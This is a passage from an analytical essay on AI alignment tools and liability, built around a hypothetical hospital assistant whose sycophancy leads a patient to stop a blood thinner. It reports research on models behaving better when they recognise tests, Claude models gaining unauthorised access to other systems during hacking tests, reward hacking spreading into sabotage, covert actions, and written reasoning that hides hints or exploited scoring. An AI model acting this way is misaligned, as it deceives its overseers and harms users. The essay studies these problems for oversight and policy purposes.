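Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved them, or they may have realised they were being tested. The difference matters because an improvement from training should last after release, while good behaviour put on for a test may not. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

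Researchers can partly check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, so part of its good record had depended on recognising them. This is probably a minor problem for the hospital's assistant, since a test question about a blood thinner can copy a real one. It is more serious for tests of hacking or sabotage, which need an invented situation.

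### Reading what a model has already done

Software can also search transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of them and in July 2026 reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

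Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. No team of people could have read that much, so a tool like this lets a developer learn far more about its models. But the tool missed one of the four incidents the first time, because someone had to decide where to look.

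The hospital's deployer could do something similar. Having a program read all 2.4 million of a year's conversations would cost $120,000 at $0.05 each, which is more than the $96,000 of harm it could prevent. If a simple word search first picked out the 2% of conversations that mention stopping or skipping a medicine, the program would read only 48,000 conversations, for $2,400, and a nurse could telephone the patients who had received bad advice. The patient in the altered case used unusual words, so a word search might well have missed that conversation too.

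### Turning a written rule into behaviour

Knowing about a fault helps a company little if it cannot correct it. One way to make a model follow a behaviour specification, which sets out how it should act, is to build the specification into the training reward. Suppose patients' ratings give 0.9 to an answer that agrees with stopping a needed drug and 0.6 to one that warns against it. If the deployer adds a grading program that subtracts 0.5 from any answer approving the stop, the agreeing answer scores 0.4 and training favours the warning.

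The written rule has the intended effect only if the grader catches more than 60% of the agreeing answers. If it catches half, their average score is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and training still favours them over the warning.

Another method teaches the model to reason about the rules before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 on principles that forbade covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that recognising a test made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

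Developers can also try to stop a narrow fault from spreading. MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic had seen models go from cheating on programming tasks to sabotage. When the team told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated as much as before, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Other teams that tried similar prompts had mixed results.

All these methods address faults that someone has already thought of. The deployer could not have written a penalty for agreeing to stop a drug unless it had considered that patients might reward agreement. Once it had considered this, it could easily have tried the penalty, and it could no longer say that the behaviour was outside its control.

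### Tracing an answer to training examples

After the stroke, the deployer might suspect the ratings but have millions of them. Retraining the assistant without each rating in turn would show which ones mattered, at an absurd cost. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics for neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

influence of z = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

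Here z is a training example, L is the model's error on it, θ is the model's parameters, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the bad answer. ∇ denotes the list of changes in a quantity when each parameter is raised slightly. H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final parameters, which affects how far they would move if one example were given more weight. A positive influence means that giving z more weight would have raised f.

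A toy model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. The parameter is the model's estimate of the rating that patients give an answer that agrees with them. Training minimises the average of ½(θ − r)² over ten ratings r. Nine patients gave two stars and one gave five, so θ settles at the average, 2.3. H is 1 for this error, and if f is θ, the influence of a rating is r − θ, which is 2.7 for the five-star rating and −0.3 for each two-star rating.

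Each rating has a tenth of the weight, so the formula predicts that deleting the five-star rating would lower θ by 0.27. Averaging the remaining nine ratings shows that θ would actually fall by 0.3. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and with only ten ratings, deleting one is a larger change than that.

For a large model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it. In a 2025 paper, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced the answers of a model with eight billion parameters through more than 160 billion tokens of training text. They found that the passages that most influenced a factual answer often didn't state the fact, and that an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. Someone looking for the source of a model's bad medical advice could therefore find a web page that gives the same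 advice and wrongly conclude that the page caused the model's answer.

The method also works better for the first stage of training than for reinforcement learning, where the model's own replies become the training examples and change as it learns. The deployer could retrain the model once without the ratings that had the highest influence scores, then ask the new version the patient's question many times. If it gave the bad answer less often, that would be much better evidence of those ratings' effect than the scores are.

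None of this would show whether the patient would have stopped the drug anyway.

### Tracing an answer to internal features

Training data shows where a tendency came from, and a model's internal features may show what happened during one conversation. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a drug's name or a user's annoyance. Researchers can see which features were active before an answer, and can weaken one to test whether the answer changes. If weakening a feature for pleasing the user made the assistant recommend seeing a doctor, that feature had helped cause the bad advice.

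In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to map how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku led to one another and finally to a word. They reported that the maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those maps simplified what the model did. A court would need to know whether a map of the patient's conversation gave that kind of insight.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add a reason for caution that would remain even with better maps. A few experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour slowly and after the event, even though nobody could have predicted it. Such an explanation helps the deployer answer the patient, but it is not evidence that the deployer should have known beforehand.

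### Asking the model for its reasons

After the Hugging Face break-in, AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, and Fortune (2026) reported that one question was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. One place to look for an answer is the reasoning that many models write out before they reply. If that text were a faithful record, the patient could read it to learn why the assistant had agreed.

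Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit faulty scoring on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

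Those models are now old, and the figures may have changed. The experiment's design is still useful because it compares what a model wrote with what demonstrably changed its answer. In the hospital case, an investigator could likewise rerun the conversation without the patient's complaint about being tired of the pills. If the assistant then advised seeing a doctor, the complaint had made the difference, regardless of the reasoning the assistant wrote.

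Explanations given afterwards can also be wrong. Lindsey's team asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned to do it another way.

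Training that rewards reasoning for looking good can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence has a strong reason not to base training rewards on it.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues described training a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession, a short statement of which instructions it had obeyed and which it had broken. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and confessing did not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

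That is a good result for misconduct that a model can recognise, such as cheating on a test. But the hospital's assistant may have had nothing to confess, because nothing in its training marked the agreeable answer as wrong. A confession also would not make the assistant answerable to the patient, though the deployer could use it as evidence when giving its own account.

### Meaningful human control

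These tools help only if someone is in a position to use them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the whole arrangement of people, organisations and software for what they call meaningful human control. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it philosophically in 2018, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responding to reasons. It requires the arrangement to pass two tests, called tracking and tracing, but does not require a person to approve every action.

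Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The hospital's assistant responded to the patient's wish to hear that stopping was fine, but it failed this test because it ignored the patient's reason for taking the drug. The software does not have to do all the tracking itself. A pharmacist who reviewed every conversation about stopping a medicine could restore tracking in the arrangement as a whole without any change to the model.

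Asking whose reasons a system serves also brings in people whom a narrow search for fault misses. In the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to Uber, which chose to test unfinished software on public roads, and to Arizona's authorities, who allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. They think both deserve some of the blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

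Tracing requires that, for each important action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it meets two conditions. They must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, and they must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it and be able to act accordingly. In the hospital case, the engineer who chose the ratings understood the training but had probably never met a patient, and the hospital's medical director, who understood patients, did not understand the training. Their combined knowledge would not pass the test, because one person must have both parts.

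The hospital group could appoint a doctor with the power to switch the assistant off, and the deployer could train that doctor in the assistant's weaknesses. Without the power to switch it off, the doctor would only be a new moral crumple zone. A doctor who had that power but left the assistant running after a warning could be to blame for doing so, just as a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon into battle can be to blame for the civilians it kills. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about extending this reasoning to individual engineers, who have less say in what managers decide.

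Khomkhunsorn goes further in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), arguing that partial or indirect control is enough for blame, so there is no real gap in culpability. He is more worried that people who rely on automated systems may stop regarding the results as their own. He borrows Mary Cummings's term "moral buffer" for this distance between people and the consequences of their actions.

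Alignment tools could add to the buffer by making people feel less need to think for themselves. An engineer who sees that a grading program has passed 150,000 conversations may feel that the checking is done and there is nothing left to think about. Having the engineer read some of the conversations would help, even if it found no more faults. But a doctor or engineer can understand an assistant's general weaknesses very well and still not know about a fault that appears once in 50,000 conversations. Passing the tracing test ensures that there is someone to ask, but it doesn't settle whether that person did anything wrong.

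### METR's review of a claim of low risk

The hospital's deployer has to show that one product is safe enough for one purpose. Developers of the most advanced models make a much larger claim when they say that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

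Anthropic supports this rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It also considers severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour very unlikely, partly because its own assessment would probably have detected it. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is harder to rule out, so Anthropic also relies on safeguards to limit the damage from it.

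METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

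So the strongest reason for confidence in July 2026 was that the models could not do enough damage, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. It should not reassure the hospital group, because even an assistant with ordinary abilities can hurt a patient with one bad sentence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing.

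METR's reviews of the risk from AI that automates research, a related subject, show a similar gap between a conclusion and the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier model posed a very low risk of this kind, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR relied partly on its own tests instead. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

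METR had far more access for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers can learn that an independent reviewer agreed with the company, but they cannot check most of the reviewer's reasons. If such a claim came before a court, agreement alone should count for less than the reasons behind it.

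### The hospital case with cheaper grading

Much smaller improvements could change the verdict in the hospital case. The test of 150,000 conversations was too expensive to require because clinicians graded them at $5 each, or $750,000 in total. If a program can grade each conversation for $0.05, the test costs $7,500. It still has a 95% chance of revealing the fault and averting about $91,000 of harm in the first year, 12 times its cost. Skipping it would then be negligent under the Hand test, as it would be at any grading price below about 61 cents a conversation.

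A grading program makes mistakes, so the calculation needs another step. If the program recognises only a share c of the bad answers, the chance of finding the fault is

1 − (1 − c/50,000)^150,000

If the program recognises 80% of bad answers, the chance is 91%. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of conversations, clinicians would have to check about 1,500 good answers at $5 each, which would add $7,500 and bring the total cost to $15,000. The test would still pay for itself even if the program recognised only 6% of bad answers.

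Using a program to grade an assistant's answers would be worthless if the program recognised none of the bad ones, which could easily happen. A deployer might train the grader on the same patient ratings it used to train the assistant, and the grader would then approve of agreeable answers too. The deployer should first have clinicians write bad answers and test the grader on them.

With reliable grading at this price, the altered case could hardly occur as described. It assumed that the deployer had tested for as long as any reasonable company would. When that meant a few thousand conversations, testing would usually miss the fault, and nobody was to blame for the stroke. Now that cheaper grading has raised the number to 150,000, testing would usually find it. A stroke that happens because nobody ran the test is preventable, and somebody is to blame for it, even though the model and the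 patient are the same as before.

The change should not apply retroactively. A deployer that released its assistant when only clinicians could grade the answers was not negligent at release just because a cheaper method appeared two years later. But if the deployer is still selling the assistant, it now has reason to run the test.

### The incentive not to look

A company may see this progress as a threat, because each new tool expands the range of faults it should have known about, and it can't claim ignorance of the faults it finds. This strengthens the incentive not to look for faults, which already worried Rane and Ramakrishnan.

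Suppose the deployer suspects that its assistant has a fault like this one, which would cost $40,000 to repair. Suppose also that under a negligence rule, only one in ten injured patients could prove that the deployer had skipped a test it should have run.

| Average cost to the deployer in the first year | If it does not test | If it tests and repairs what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $9,600 | $45,500 |
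| Strict liability | $96,000 | $50,300 |

Under a negligence rule, the deployer saves about $36,000 by not testing, even though testing would prevent $91,000 of harm. Under strict liability, testing is cheaper for the deployer than not testing.

These figures assume that every injured patient recovers the full loss under strict liability. In practice, causation is harder to prove when a company keeps few records. Strict liability therefore works better with a duty to keep and disclose conversations, such as the European rule that presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence.

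Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object more broadly to relying on liability, because it does not cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm and because rich companies can afford to pay. They want professional cultures like aviation's, in which people look for dangers because they see it as part of their job. In such a culture, someone at the deployer might have asked early on whether patients would reward agreement, which would have taken almost no effort.

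Required audits address the incentive more directly, because a company can no longer choose not to look. Once an auditor has documented that the assistant agrees with patients who want to stop taking a drug they need, a deployer that doesn't fix the fault is knowingly taking the risk. Even voluntary outside review can prompt a company to find what it had overlooked. While assembling data to share with METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search had missed.

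A weak audit could make matters worse. If the deployer chose the auditor, limited it to 5,000 conversations and could veto its report, patients would learn very little from a clean result, but the deployer could use it in court. A law that requires audits should also specify how large a test must be, what access the auditor gets, and which findings the company may withhold from the public.

### What no technique closes

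Some faults will remain too rare to be worth finding. An assistant that gave its bad answer once in 50 million conversations would do about $96 of expected harm a year at one hospital group. Finding the fault with 95% confidence would take 150 million test conversations, which would cost $7.5 million even with cheap grading. Nobody would be negligent for skipping that test, but a patient somewhere would eventually have a stroke because of the bad answer, and that patient's compensation would depend on the law.

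No tool can find someone to blame for a harm if everyone was careful. Better records could show how much care the staff took, but they could not make an innocent engineer deserve punishment.

Even with better control, people must still decide what the assistant should do. A competent adult may refuse a blood thinner, and some patients have good reasons to. A specification could make the assistant refer every patient who wants to stop the drug to a doctor, or it could let the assistant explain the risks and accept the patient's decision. Some patients will feel dismissed under the stricter rule and stop without telling anyone, and some will stop under the more permissive rule after a conversation that seemed to allow it. Under either rule, a patient will probably have a stroke eventually, and the people who chose the rule should be ready to explain their choice.
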